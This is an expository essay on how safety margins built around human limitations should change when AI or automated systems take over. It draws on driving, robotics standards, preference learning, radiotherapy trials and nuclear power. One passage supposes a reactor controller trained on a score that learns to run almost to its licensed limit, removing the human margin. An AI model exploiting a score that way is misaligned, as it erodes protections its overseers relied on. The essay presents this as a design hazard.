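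Still, a forgotten hazard does as much harm as an unknowable one until somebody remembers it. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of car airbags. Before airbags came into wide use around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies representing people of many weights, including infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, until engineers studied real crashes and changed the design. Margins are most useful in that early period of use, and a new AI system for driving or dosing starts there.

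The argument does not establish how large the margin should be. The 12 m in the example was an invented figure, and a designer who adds an allowance for the unknown has to invent one too. People who want to keep the human margin prefer it because others have used it for a long time without disaster, so their case depends on how much that record proves.

### When an old practice is evidence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would refuse permission until the reformer could explain what the fence was for. This principle, now known as Chesterton's fence, puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the change. By this principle, a designer who cannot say why plant operators stay ten degrees below the limit should not let an AI system go closer to it.

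Keeping a margin makes most sense where the practice behind it developed through failures. Galambos, a professor of civil engineering, wrote that safety factors "have evolved from past successful and unsuccessful performance" and from research. A factor with that history can reflect accidents that no living engineer remembers. An article in American Scientist describes Paul Sibly's research on large metal bridges that collapsed after designers stretched a proven method to fit new situations. Sibly and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, noticed that the collapses came roughly 30 years apart. Perhaps each generation of engineers forgot the reasons for its predecessors' caution, but with so few collapses, the pattern could also be chance.

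If nothing fails, people can follow a practice for decades without learning how much margin it needs. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a building and that, since most structures never collapse, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown. By contrast, engineers who work on water pipes and spillways can watch how their designs perform. A hundred years without a collapse suggests that a margin is large enough, but doesn't show whether half of it would have been enough.

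Teichgräber recounts that British engineers used a safety factor of 2.0 for reinforcing steel in the early twentieth century. In 1939, when steel was short, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. According to a history that Moynihan and Allwood cite, British safety factors for structural steel fell from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 under the Eurocode that took over in 2010. Engineers had reasons to lower these margins, since steel had become more consistent and theory had improved, and they lowered them in stages.

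A few wartime years are a weak test, however. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing per year, which is the level Teichgräber calculated for the Eurocode wind designs. Over six years, the expected number of collapses is 0.18. If a change of method makes failure 4.22 times as likely, the expected number rises to 0.76, but there is still a 47% chance of no collapses, so engineers could easily conclude that the change had done no harm.

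A margin also tends to grow, whatever the danger, when the person who sets it is blamed if it is too small and somebody else pays if it is too large. The Use Less Group, a research group at Cambridge, found that designers typically specify 30–40% more steel than a building needs. It attributes this mainly to "unjustified conservatism", because designers worry that clients will change the building late in the project. Moynihan and Allwood, as noted above, attribute it to saving labour. Whichever explanation is right, the reason for the extra steel is known and has little to do with collapse, so by Chesterton's own test a designer may remove it.

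A designer can look for signs that a margin is more than habit. Old incident reports may explain it, or the people who use it may be able to describe a near miss. A margin that widens as conditions get worse probably reflects a real risk, as when the drivers in the phone experiment left more room while typing. The average gap between cars on a motorway is poor evidence of how much room drivers need, because most people who follow too closely arrive unharmed and so get little correction.

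### The same mistake in every copy

Replacing many people with copies of one system changes how failures are distributed, even if each copy is as reliable as the person it replaces. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a particular hazard. About ten will fail, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and more than 25 will fail less than once in 10,000 trials. If 1,000 copies instead share one model of the hazard, and that model has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that no copy will fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number of failures is still ten, but the standard deviation is 99.5.

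Real copies fall between these extremes, because they meet the hazard in different places and conditions. Even a correlation of only 0.1 between the failures of any two copies would raise the standard deviation to about 32, ten times the figure for independent people. These figures are calculated, and the correlation for any actual system would have to be measured.

People's errors are not independent either. British builders had used large concrete panels for high blocks since 1958, and after Ronan Point the minister told Parliament that designers, government departments and professional bodies had all failed to appreciate the danger. He expected to have perhaps 200 blocks inspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about machinery. If three safety valves each fail once in 1,000 times, the chance of all three failing is higher than one in a billion, because the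 same fire or maintenance mistake can disable them together.

Someone who counts only expected harm will see no difference between the two groups of 1,000. In his entry, Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second has half the expected deaths, yet Hansson thinks a person can reasonably prefer the first to avoid the larger disaster. There are practical reasons to agree with him. Hospitals can treat ten casualties more easily than 1,000, and scattered failures give a warning that one large failure does not. But engineers who find a fault in a shared model can fix every copy at once, which is much quicker than retraining 1,000 people. This helps only if the failures come slowly enough for someone to act on the first.

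Shared errors are also a reason not to let a system set its margin from its own stated uncertainty. If the model is wrongly confident, every copy will choose a small margin when it needs a large one. A fixed human margin does not depend on the model, so it can turn some shared mistakes into near misses. However, it does not restore the variety found among people. Human drivers' following gaps vary from moment to moment, so a hazard that requires a two-second gap would catch many of them only some of the time, while a fleet that always kept the average human gap of 1.4 seconds would fail every time. To spread the risk as people do, an operator would need both margins and systems that differ from one another.

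### Imposing risk on other people

Suppose a delivery firm shortens the gap its automated vans keep behind other vehicles so that they can make more deliveries. The firm earns more by exposing the drivers in front to a greater risk of a rear-end collision. Many people would say the firm has no right to do this for its own gain, even if the extra risk is small.

Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a basis for that judgement. Hansson proposes that each person has a moral right not to be put at risk of harm by others, but that other considerations can override this right. They often must, because a strict version would forbid anyone to drive through a town where other people live. Hansson suggests using reciprocity to decide when to override it. One person may expose another to the risks of driving because the other may do the same in return, and a risk is acceptable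 if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. The firm's shorter gap fails this test if only the firm gains. It might pass if closer spacing also eased congestion for the drivers who bear the risk.

Too much caution also harms people who never agreed to it. A van that hangs back delays everyone behind it. Surplus steel in buildings causes carbon emissions, and Construction Management reports an estimate that removing it worldwide would avoid 214 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That estimate scales up from the 23 British designs and is very uncertain, but even a small fraction of those emissions would harm people with no connection to the buildings. A firm that keeps a wide margin to protect itself from lawsuits may be just as self-interested as one that cuts it.

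The moral argument therefore gives some preference to the existing margin, which is not always the larger one, because other people have arranged their behaviour around it and a firm that cuts it exposes them to a new risk. It also counts against a system that keeps a much longer gap than people do, since on a busy road this would cause a new delay for the traffic behind.

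## The case for sorting margins by what each one protects

People who would sort margins accept part of each of the other two arguments. Before changing a margin, they would divide it by purpose:

1. List everything the margin may do, using incident reports, interviews with the people who keep it and records of when it widens.
2. Remove the part that covers personal uncertainty, as far as tests show that the system does not share the weakness, and add room for any weaknesses of the system's own.
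3. Keep the part that covers unmodelled hazards and the part that serves other people.
4. Recalculate the part that depends on conditions whenever the conditions change.
5. Leave any part that nobody can explain as it is.

The last step is where sorting differs most from recalculation, which removes any margin the formula does not require. That step applies Chesterton's fence to each part of the margin separately, so one unexplained part is not a reason to keep all the others.

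### A three-second gap, line by line

At 30 m/s a three-second headway is 90 m, measured from the front of one car to the front of the next. The car ahead takes up about 4.5 m, leaving a gap of about 85.5 m. In the earlier worked example, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds travels 45 m before braking and needs another 19 m because the car ahead may brake harder than hers. That leaves 21.5 m. Suppose 9 m of it allows for misjudging the distance by eye, and the other 12.5 m covers everything else, such as dangers she has not thought of, room for other drivers and a smoother ride. The 9 m and 12.5 m are invented, since no driver could supply these figures.

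| Part of the gap | Driver | Machine, after sorting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the car ahead | 4.5 m | 4.5 m | Fixed |
| Response time | 45 m | 9 m | Personal uncertainty; the machine responds in 0.3 s |
| Unequal brakes | 19 m | 19 m | Depends on conditions, which are the same here |
| Misjudged distance | 9 m | 9 m | The machine's camera has an error of 10% at 90 m |
| Everything else | 12.5 m | 12.5 m | Unmodelled hazards, other people, unexplained |
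| Total | 90 m (3.0 s) | 54 m (1.8 s) | |

The result happens to equal the German recommendation of 1.8 seconds and is well above the 1.1 seconds that full recalculation gave. It is slightly below the British advice of two seconds, so a system that follows that advice would stop shrinking the gap at two seconds. A sensor accurate to 1 m would reduce the total to 46 m, or about 1.5 seconds. If the machine is on a wet patch while the car ahead is on dry road, the allowance for brakes rises from 19 m to 56 m and the total rises to 91 m, slightly more than the driver's original gap.

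Adding the parts of a margin together makes sense when they cover things that can go wrong together, like weak brakes and a misjudged distance, but not when they leave room that other people use. A driver who wants to merge can use all the clear road between two cars, including the 45 m that the following driver kept for her own slow reactions. If merging takes 70 m of clear road, a self-driving car has to leave 70 m when somebody wants to merge, however fast it reacts. A designer should therefore work out how much gap the car needs for its own safety and how much other drivers need, and keep the larger of the two. On an otherwise empty road, nobody needs to merge, so the gap can shrink to what the car needs.

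### A safety distance with separate terms

Factories already use a safety distance that engineers have divided by purpose. When a robot arm works near people without a fence, it can use *speed and separation monitoring*, in which sensors track the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before it could hit anyone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 titled *Robots and robotic devices*, covers this method. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the distance formula is now in a binding annex. The distance is therefore a rule, and a factory that keeps exactly to it has no margin beyond the rule. The formula is:

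S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a real robot arm with a top speed of 1 m/s. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, worked through an illustrative case at the same speed.

| Term | What it covers | Measurement uncertainty? | Svarny and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
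|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | No | 0.85 m | 1.12 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | No | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | No | 0.22 m | 0.25 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | No | 0 m | 0.33 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Yes | 0 m | Included in C |
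| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Yes | 0.0001 m | Included in C |
| Total | | | 1.17 m | 1.90 m |

Better measurement alone would not shorten this distance much. In the second example, perfect knowledge of both positions would save less than 0.33 m of the 1.90 m. More than half of the total is the distance a person walks, at an assumed 1.6 m/s, during the 0.2 seconds the robot takes to react and the 0.5 seconds it takes to stop. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), that walking speed applies unless the system monitors how fast the person is moving.

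A better robot can stop sooner, which gives people less time to walk toward it, but it can't change how fast they walk. The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 cm to the distance needed between them. Reaction time includes the time an AI model takes to compute its next action, so a robot with a more capable but slower model needs more room.

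The distance also changes with the robot's speed. Yang and colleagues describe a workstation with only 1.5 m available, which is too little for their example. With their other figures unchanged, slowing the robot from 1 m/s to about 0.72 m/s would make 1.5 m enough. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot arm stops when anyone enters an inner zone, runs at full speed when the outer zone is clear, and in between continuously adjusts its speed in proportion to the person's distance.

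A machine that reacts and stops much faster can work much closer to people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a distance of 0.24 m for an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within a tenth of a second, before any allowance for reach or for error in the person's position. That total includes only 5 cm for braking, but an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in a tenth of a second travels 25 cm, so 0.44 m is more realistic.

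New machines can also have weaknesses that the old ones lacked. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its gait and balance, and that the robot may be walking towards the person it has to avoid. The safety distance around a robot arm bolted to the floor doesn't have to allow for either.

Even when a formula lists margins as separate terms, one term can protect against several things. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that a person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops, and relies on C to cover the error when the person moves jerkily. A designer who cut C because a new sensor detects hands sooner would remove that allowance too. Svarny and colleagues entered zero for the error in the person's position, although their depth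 camera had no safety rating. They added 11 to 21 cm for the parts of the body and the robot around each tracked point, but if the camera's error uses up some of that, less is left for the body. Margins are likely to overlap more in a driver's habits than in a formula that engineers wrote down.

### Keeping the whole margin and taking the gain as safety

Another middle view avoids sorting. The system keeps the whole human margin and treats the freed margin as extra safety.

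In the earlier example of spilt diesel, cutting the margin from 23.3 m to 9.3 m made the system more likely to fail than the driver. If the system keeps the full 23.3 m, it fails about 0.2% of the time, compared with 13% for the driver.

This policy is also easy to apply, because nobody has to find out why people kept the margin, and an inspector can check a distance without knowing the system's errors. The people who relied on the old gap still have it. Althoff and Lösch in effect tested this policy when they replayed recorded traffic, and they found that far fewer gaps were unsafe for machines than for people.

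The objection to keeping every margin is that most of the extra room does little against ordinary errors. For the system with a spread of 4 m, a margin of 12 m is too small only about once in 740 times. The other 11.3 m is justified only if hazards outside the calculation are common or serious enough, and nobody can measure how common they are. Keeping every margin also preserves some that never had much to do with safety, like the spare steel that designers leave in beams to save labour. The human margin may also be too small for the system in some conditions, so a designer would still have to let the system lengthen it.

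The choice between the two middle views depends largely on how reliably a designer can sort the parts of a margin. A designer who often mistakes a protective part for a human weakness would do less harm by leaving the whole margin alone.

### Why a margin does not reveal its purpose

To sort a margin, a designer has to know why people kept it, and the same behaviour can have many reasons. An observer who sees only that a driver keeps a margin of 23.3 m could explain it in any of these ways:

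| What the observer assumes about the driver | Cost ratio that then fits 23.3 m | Margin for a system with a spread of 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 10 m | 99 to 1 | 9.3 m |
| Spread of 20 m | About 7 to 1 | 4.7 m |
| Spread of 5 m | More than 600,000 to 1 | 18.6 m |
| Spread of 10 m, plus 12 m for hazards outside the calculation | About 7 to 1 | 16.5 m |

The best margin is a multiple of the spread of the driver's errors in judging distance, but an observer sees only the product. A margin of 23.3 m could come from a multiple of 2.33 and a spread of 10 m, or from a multiple of 1.165 and a spread of 20 m. In the first case the driver judges distances fairly well and cares a great deal about falling short, while in the second the driver judges them badly and cares much less. A system that adopts the driver's concern for safety but has its own spread of 4 m should keep 9.3 m in the first case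 and 4.7 m in the second. If the designer assumes the second case when the first is true, the system's margin will be too small about 12% of the time instead of 1%.

Every explanation in the table predicts the same 23.3 m, so watching the driver for longer in the same conditions does not help. Watching her in different conditions helps a little. If fog doubles her spread, her margin doubles to 46.6 m under the first three explanations but rises only to 34.6 m under the last, because the 12 m does not change. Watching her in fog can therefore reveal a fixed allowance, but separating the first three explanations requires measuring her spread directly, for example by having her judge distances that an instrument also records.

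In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove a related result for yes-or-no decisions. Their example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack 99 times worse than unnecessary treatment will treat every patient whose chance of having one is above 1%. An observer who knows each patient's chance, given what the doctor knew, can find the point at which the doctor starts to treat and calculate from it how much worse the doctor considers a missed heart attack. Obvious cases don't help, because all doctors decide them the same way. Halving the error in the estimate takes about twice as many uncertain cases.

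Laidlaw and Russell show that the method still works when the doctor overlooks some of the information, provided the observer knows what the doctor overlooks. If the observer does not know, the method becomes harder and needs further assumptions. Traffic recordings have this problem because they contain the positions of the cars but not what each driver noticed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour fits any goal, given a suitable account of how the person plans. A driver who leaves a three-second gap may want to avoid a crash and plan well, or she may want to crash and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would cause one. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because reversing both the goal and the planning adds almost no complexity. Some absurd explanations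 are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the driver wants nothing and just happens to drive that way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about people that do not come from their behaviour.

Designers can easily add the assumption that drivers do not want to crash, so the absurd explanations cause few practical problems. The explanations in the table are harder to rule out because they all describe drivers who want to stay safe.

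### What each training method does with a margin

A system trained by imitation learning copies the whole margin, including the parts that compensate for human weaknesses. Traffic recordings, for example, probably include some drivers who left extra room because they were typing on their phones. A system trained on those recordings would learn to leave slightly longer gaps, even though it doesn't have that distraction. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a system both to imitate experts and to respect the limits found in their demonstrations. Those limits still come from what the experts did, so the method doesn't separate out the ones that exist only because people react slowly. In practice, imitation comes close to keeping the whole margin and taking the gain as safety, except that it also copies margins that were too small.

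Training a system to maximise a goal under written rules tends to remove the margin beyond the rules. If a reactor controller earns points for output and loses them only for exceeding the licensed temperature, each degree below the limit lowers its score. It will learn to run almost ten degrees hotter than the human operator did, leaving only enough room below the limit for fluctuations in its own temperature control. A designer can prevent this by building the margin into the score or the limit, but only if they know the margin exists.

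Safety filters have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues describe a filter that sits between a learned controller and the robot's motors. At every step, it selects the action closest to the controller's proposed action that satisfies a safety condition. When the proposed action breaks the condition, the closest permitted action only just satisfies it. The filter can therefore enforce a rule if its model of the robot is accurate, but it adds no margin beyond the one its designers wrote into the condition.

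*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from behaviour so that a system can pursue them in its own way. It seems a natural method for sorting margins, because a system that had learned a driver's concern for safety could apply it with faster reactions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer it to imitation when a system has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. But most versions assume that people choose the best action for their goals, apart from random mistakes, and weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, assumptions that do not fit a cautious driver well.

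Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, developed a version of inverse reinforcement learning for cautious people and tested it on ten drivers in a simulator. Each driver had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead randomly braked, accelerated or carried on (a 30% chance each) or changed lanes (a 10% chance). The drivers knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The researchers fitted a model to one minute of each person's driving and used it to predict another minute.

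Their model assumes that a driver considers a range of possible probabilities and picks the action with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them. If the range contains only the true probabilities, the driver is neutral about risk. One driver, who stayed about three car lengths back (roughly 13 m), was neutral in this sense. Another stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the chance of braking were between 50% and 85%. The model's errors in predicting this cautious driver's distance were 22% smaller than those of a model that assumed neutrality. For the other nine drivers, the improvement ranged from 2.6% to 18.6%.

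The model predicts cautious driving better, but it does not show why drivers are cautious. A driver who overestimates the chance that the car ahead will brake at 85% gives braking about the same weight as one who knows the chance is 30% but considers the consequences 2.8 times as bad as the first driver does. A system that knows the true probability should follow more closely in the first case and stay back in the second. The model also used the same reaction timing for everyone, so a driver who stayed back because of slow reactions would look unusually afraid of braking. For one driver, the fitted probability of braking was very low, even though that driver often braked early to keep a safe distance. The fitted probabilities are therefore doubtful evidence of what the drivers believed.

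Other researchers try to infer limits instead of goals. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) assumes that the expert's goal is already known. Its method computes a way to pursue that goal, then marks as forbidden the situations that this solution enters and the expert avoids. In the reactor example, more heat gives more output, but the operator always stops ten degrees short of the limit. The method would therefore put the limit at the operator's usual temperature, which keeps the whole margin but hides that it is a margin. Careful people also leave few records of what happens beyond a limit, a problem that *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses.

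*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) comes closest to sorting. Its method groups experts by how they behave, then treats the limits they all respect as shared constraints and the remaining differences as personal preferences. That division could misclassify safety margins in both directions. All drivers react slowly compared with a machine, so room they all leave for slow reactions would look like a shared constraint, and the system would keep it. If only a few drivers leave extra room before a blind bend because they once met a fallen tree there, their caution would look like a personal preference, and a designer might drop it.

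## When better measurement made smaller margins safe and when it did not

Recalculating a margin and sorting it both rely on somebody's measurement of the system's errors, and that measurement can be wrong.

In the earlier example, engineers estimated the spread of a system's errors at 4 m and gave it a margin of 9.3 m, which would be too small once in a hundred times. If the true spread is 8 m, that margin is too small about 12% of the time. The system still judges distance better than the driver it replaced, whose spread was 10 m, but it falls short 12 times as often as she did because its margin, unlike hers, was too small for its errors.

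The table shows the penalties for such mistakes, again at 1 unit for each unnecessary metre and 99 for each missing one.

| Who sets the margin | True spread | Margin | Chance it is too small | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who knows her own spread | 10 m | 23.3 m | 1% | 27 |
| Engineers who are right about the system | 4 m | 9.3 m | 1% | 11 |
| Engineers who think 8 m is 4 m | 8 m | 9.3 m | 12% | 58 |
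| Engineers who know it is 8 m | 8 m | 18.6 m | 1% | 21 |
| Engineers who think 4 m is 8 m | 4 m | 18.6 m | Under 1 in 500,000 | 19 |

Assuming 4 m when the true figure is 8 m adds 37 units to the cost, while the opposite mistake adds only 8. Engineers who think the two figures are equally likely should therefore choose the larger margin, which costs 20 units on average, compared with 34 for the smaller one.

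Engineers can see a spread because repeated readings scatter. A constant error, or bias, is harder to find because it shows up only when the readings are compared with some other measurement. If a system with a true spread of 4 m also overestimates every gap by 5 m, its readings scatter no more than before, but the 9.3 m margin is now too small 14% of the time.

Doctors and nuclear engineers have cut safety margins after getting better instruments, with mixed results. None of these cases involves AI, apart from some recent radiotherapy software.

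### The rim of healthy tissue around a tumour

Before radiotherapy, a doctor outlines the tumour on a planning scan, along with nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells too few to see. Over the days or weeks of treatment, the patient never lies in exactly the same position twice, and organs move. The prostate, for instance, sits between the bladder and the rectum and shifts as they fill and empty. A beam that covered only the outline would sometimes miss part of the cancer, so planners add a margin of a few millimetres on every side, which means irradiating some healthy tissue. For prostate patients, that tissue often includes parts of the bladder and rectum, and the dose to them causes many of the side effects. Hospitals usually choose the width of this margin themselves, so there may be no written minimum to compare it with.

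Many hospitals calculate the width with a formula by the physicist Marcel van Herk:

margin = 2.5 × Σ + 0.7 × σ

Here Σ is the spread of *systematic* errors, which stay the same across all of a patient's sessions, and σ is the spread of *random* errors, which change from day to day. *Markerless dynamic tumor tracking (MDTT) radiotherapy using diaphragm as a surrogate* explains that a systematic error shifts the whole dose away from the target, while random errors blur the dose around it. The formula is meant to give the target at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 90% of patients. It uses 2.5 because, when an error follows the same bell curve in all three directions, 90% of patients lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the intended position.

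*Assessment of three-dimensional set-up errors in conventional head and neck radiotherapy* measured a systematic error of 0.96 mm and a random error of 1.94 mm from front to back. The systematic error contributes 2.40 mm to the margin and the random error 1.36 mm, for a total of 3.76 mm. Halving the systematic error would cut the margin to 2.56 mm, but halving the random error, which is about twice as large, would cut it only to 3.08 mm.

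Random errors count for less because they partly cancel over many sessions, but they cancel less in a short course. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* gives a correction that adds σ²/N to Σ², where N is the number of sessions, and reduces the random part to match. With five sessions, the errors in the example would need a margin of about 4.5 mm.

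### A trial of margins half as wide

Kishan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Guided vs Computed Tomography–Guided Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, tested whether a better scanner justifies a smaller margin. Their trial, MIRAGE, randomly assigned men with prostate cancer at the University of California, Los Angeles, to radiotherapy guided by MRI or CT, and 156 of them had the treatment in five sessions.

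In the CT group, staff took a scan before each session, lined the patient up using markers implanted in the prostate, and then ran the beam for about four minutes without checking again. These men had a 4 mm margin, taken from an earlier analysis of movement and positioning errors in this kind of treatment. In the other group, an MRI scanner built into the machine imaged the prostate itself four times a second during treatment. If more than 10% of the prostate moved outside a boundary 3 mm around it, the beam stopped automatically. These men had a 2 mm margin.

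Halving the margin more than halves the healthy tissue inside it. For a round prostate of 40 ml, close to the typical size in the trial, a 4 mm margin includes about 27 ml of other tissue and a 2 mm margin about 12 ml.

Kishan and colleagues counted moderate or worse side effects during the first 90 days. The later results in the table come from Urology Times' *Amar Kishan, MD, shares 2-year data on MRI-guided vs CT-guided SBRT* (2025) and MDedge's *MRI guided SBRT cuts long term toxicities prostate cancer*.

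| Result | CT, 4 mm margin | MRI, 2 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary side effects, first 90 days | 43.4% | 24.4% |
| Bowel side effects, first 90 days | 10.5% | 0% |
| Urinary side effects, two years | 51% | 27% |
| Marked decline in bowel function, 6 to 24 months | 42.3% | 26.4% |

These are large differences from a randomised trial, but it took place at a single centre, and both doctors and patients knew which machine was used. The researchers planned for 300 patients but reduced that to about half after seeing a large early difference, and trials shortened for this reason tend to exaggerate effects. Patients' own overall urinary scores did not differ in the first three months. The machines also differed in ways other than the margin, so the trial cannot prove that the narrower margin produced the whole benefit, though Kishan and colleagues think it probably did.

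The 2 mm margin depended on the automatic stop as much as on the sharper MRI image. An MRI session continued for about 19 minutes after the first scan, nearly five times as long as a CT session, so the prostate had more time to move.

All the figures in the table measure the harm from irradiating too much tissue. If the margin is too small, the cancer can return, but this can take years to show. Lower rates of side effects therefore don't establish that 2 mm is enough.

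### A cut that may have let cancer return

Doctors in Brussels had already reduced prostate margins because guidance had improved, and they followed the patients for longer. *Impact of planning target volume margins and rectal distention on biochemical failure* (Engels, Soete and colleagues, 2014) compared two consecutive groups of 25 men. Staff positioned all of them daily using implanted markers. The first group had margins of 3 mm at the sides, 5 mm at the front and back, and 4 mm above and below. The second had 6 mm all round.

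After five years, 74% of the first group and 96% of the second were free of biochemical failure, a rise in the blood protein PSA that usually signals that prostate cancer has returned. The gap amounts to five or six patients. The men were not randomly assigned to their groups, and the hospital may have improved in other ways between treating the first group and the second.

An earlier study from the same department points to rectal distension as a cause. According to *Appropriate patient instructions can reduce prostate motion*, Engels and colleagues found in 2009 that men whose rectum was distended on the planning scan had worse PSA control, despite the markers. The 2014 study found the same link, which held after the researchers adjusted for other factors. After five years, 75% of men with a distended rectum were free of failure, compared with 89% of the others.

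*Potentials of on-line repositioning based on implanted fiducial markers* explains that a full rectum pushes the prostate forward. If the rectum is full on the day of the planning scan and emptier afterwards, the plan is wrong in the same direction session after session. Daily alignment to the markers should correct a simple shift, but it cannot correct a tilt or a change in the prostate's shape. It also does not realign the seminal vesicles, two small glands behind the prostate to which the cancer can spread. The wider margins probably covered these errors, though nobody had added them for that purpose.

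A Dutch analysis of 549 men, *Increased Risk of Biochemical and Clinical Failure for Prostate Patients* (2007), gives this explanation some support. *Appropriate patient instructions can reduce prostate motion* reports that the analysis linked a large rectum on the planning scan to treatment failure only in men at high risk of cancer in the seminal vesicles. However, those men had no markers, and staff lined them up by their bones, which is a cruder method.

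A hospital could apply van Herk's formula correctly and still get little more than half the margin it needs if it missed one source of error. Suppose the planner in the earlier example has overlooked a systematic error with a hypothetical spread of 2 mm. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so Σ rises from 0.96 to 2.22 mm and the margin should be 6.9 mm instead of 3.76 mm.

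Better imaging can solve this problem without a wider margin. *Adaptive image-guided radiotherapy (IGRT) eliminates the risk of biochemical failure* (2012) studied 962 men whose doctors used CT scans to correct for changes in the position and size of the target. With those corrections, a distended rectum no longer added to the men's risk. In MIRAGE, every patient had to have an empty rectum for the planning scan and for each session, and the MRI showed soft tissue directly. These two measures make a repeat of the Brussels result less likely, though only long follow-up can rule it out.

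### New plans every day, with help from AI

Because organs can change shape between sessions, *online adaptive radiotherapy* makes a new plan each time. The machine scans the patient, software outlines the organs again, often with AI, and the plan is ready while the patient is still on the couch. Fixed margins no longer have to allow for changes since the planning scan, but they still have to cover movement during the session and mistakes in the new outline.

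*Daily artificial intelligence-assisted adaptive small margin radiotherapy during trimodal therapy* reports on 37 people with bladder cancer treated over 740 sessions. Staff chose that day's new plan over the original in 96.9% of sessions. The volume to be treated, including the margin, changed by 14% on average and by as much as 157%. For the 26 patients whose original plans also had small margins, those plans would have given nearly the full dose to 92.9% of that volume, compared with 99.3% for the new plans. Without daily planning, a small margin would have left part of the volume with too little radiation. Avoiding this sometimes meant giving the bowel or rectum a little more.

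DARTBOARD, a randomised trial at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, tested even narrower margins in head and neck cancer. According to OncLive's *Daily Adaptive Radiotherapy Delivers Improved Efficacy and Safety Outcomes in HNSCC* (2023), 24 patients had a new plan every day and a margin of 1 mm (2 mm above and below), while 26 had standard treatment with a margin of 5 mm. Moderate or worse skin reactions affected 8% of the first group and 31% of the second. The salivary glands also received less radiation in the first group, but patients' scores for dry mouth did not differ significantly at three or six months. No cancer had returned at the edge of the treated area after a median follow-up of 9.6 months, which is too short to show that 1 mm is enough. A doctor spent 22 minutes at the console for each session, partly redrawing the outlines, so the trial is weak evidence of what the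 software could do alone. The maker of the machine funded research by the lead investigator.

Enocson, Haraldsson and colleagues, in *Daily adaptive radiotherapy in head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*, found that new daily plans broke fewer dose limits with a 2 mm margin and more with a 5 mm margin. With the wider margin, the software covered the whole enlarged target every day, even where it overlapped healthy organs. This counts against keeping the full human margin and treating the gain from better measurement as extra safety. Extra distance in driving mostly makes the trip longer, but extra margin in radiotherapy can expose healthy tissue, such as the salivary glands, to more radiation.

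Better dose figures have not always led to healthier patients. *De-escalation of head-and-neck cancer radiotherapy*, a review, found only three published randomised trials that compared side effects or quality of life with and without adaptive treatment for these cancers. In one of them, ARTIX, 30% of patients who had a new plan every week had dry mouth after a year, compared with 35% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The study described in *Online adaptive radiotherapy in pelvic and thoracic cancers* will compare side effects and outcomes for daily AI-supported planning, but it will not assign patients at random.

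### Running a reactor closer to its limit

A US nuclear reactor's licence sets a maximum heat output. Operators calculate the output mainly from the flow of feedwater into the steam generators and how much heat the water absorbs. If the flow meter reads 1% low, the calculated output is also about 1% low, so a reactor that appears to be running at 100% of its limit is actually at about 101%.

US rules required nuclear plants to show that they could survive certain accidents starting from 102% of licensed power, to allow for error in measuring power. This 2% margin is part of the rule rather than an addition to it, but the argument for cutting it is the same. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, now allows owners who prove that they measure power more accurately to use a smaller margin and raise the licensed power by the difference, a practice it calls *measurement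 uncertainty recapture*. NRC (2007) gives the example of a plant that reduces its uncertainty to 0.5% and gains 1.5% in power.

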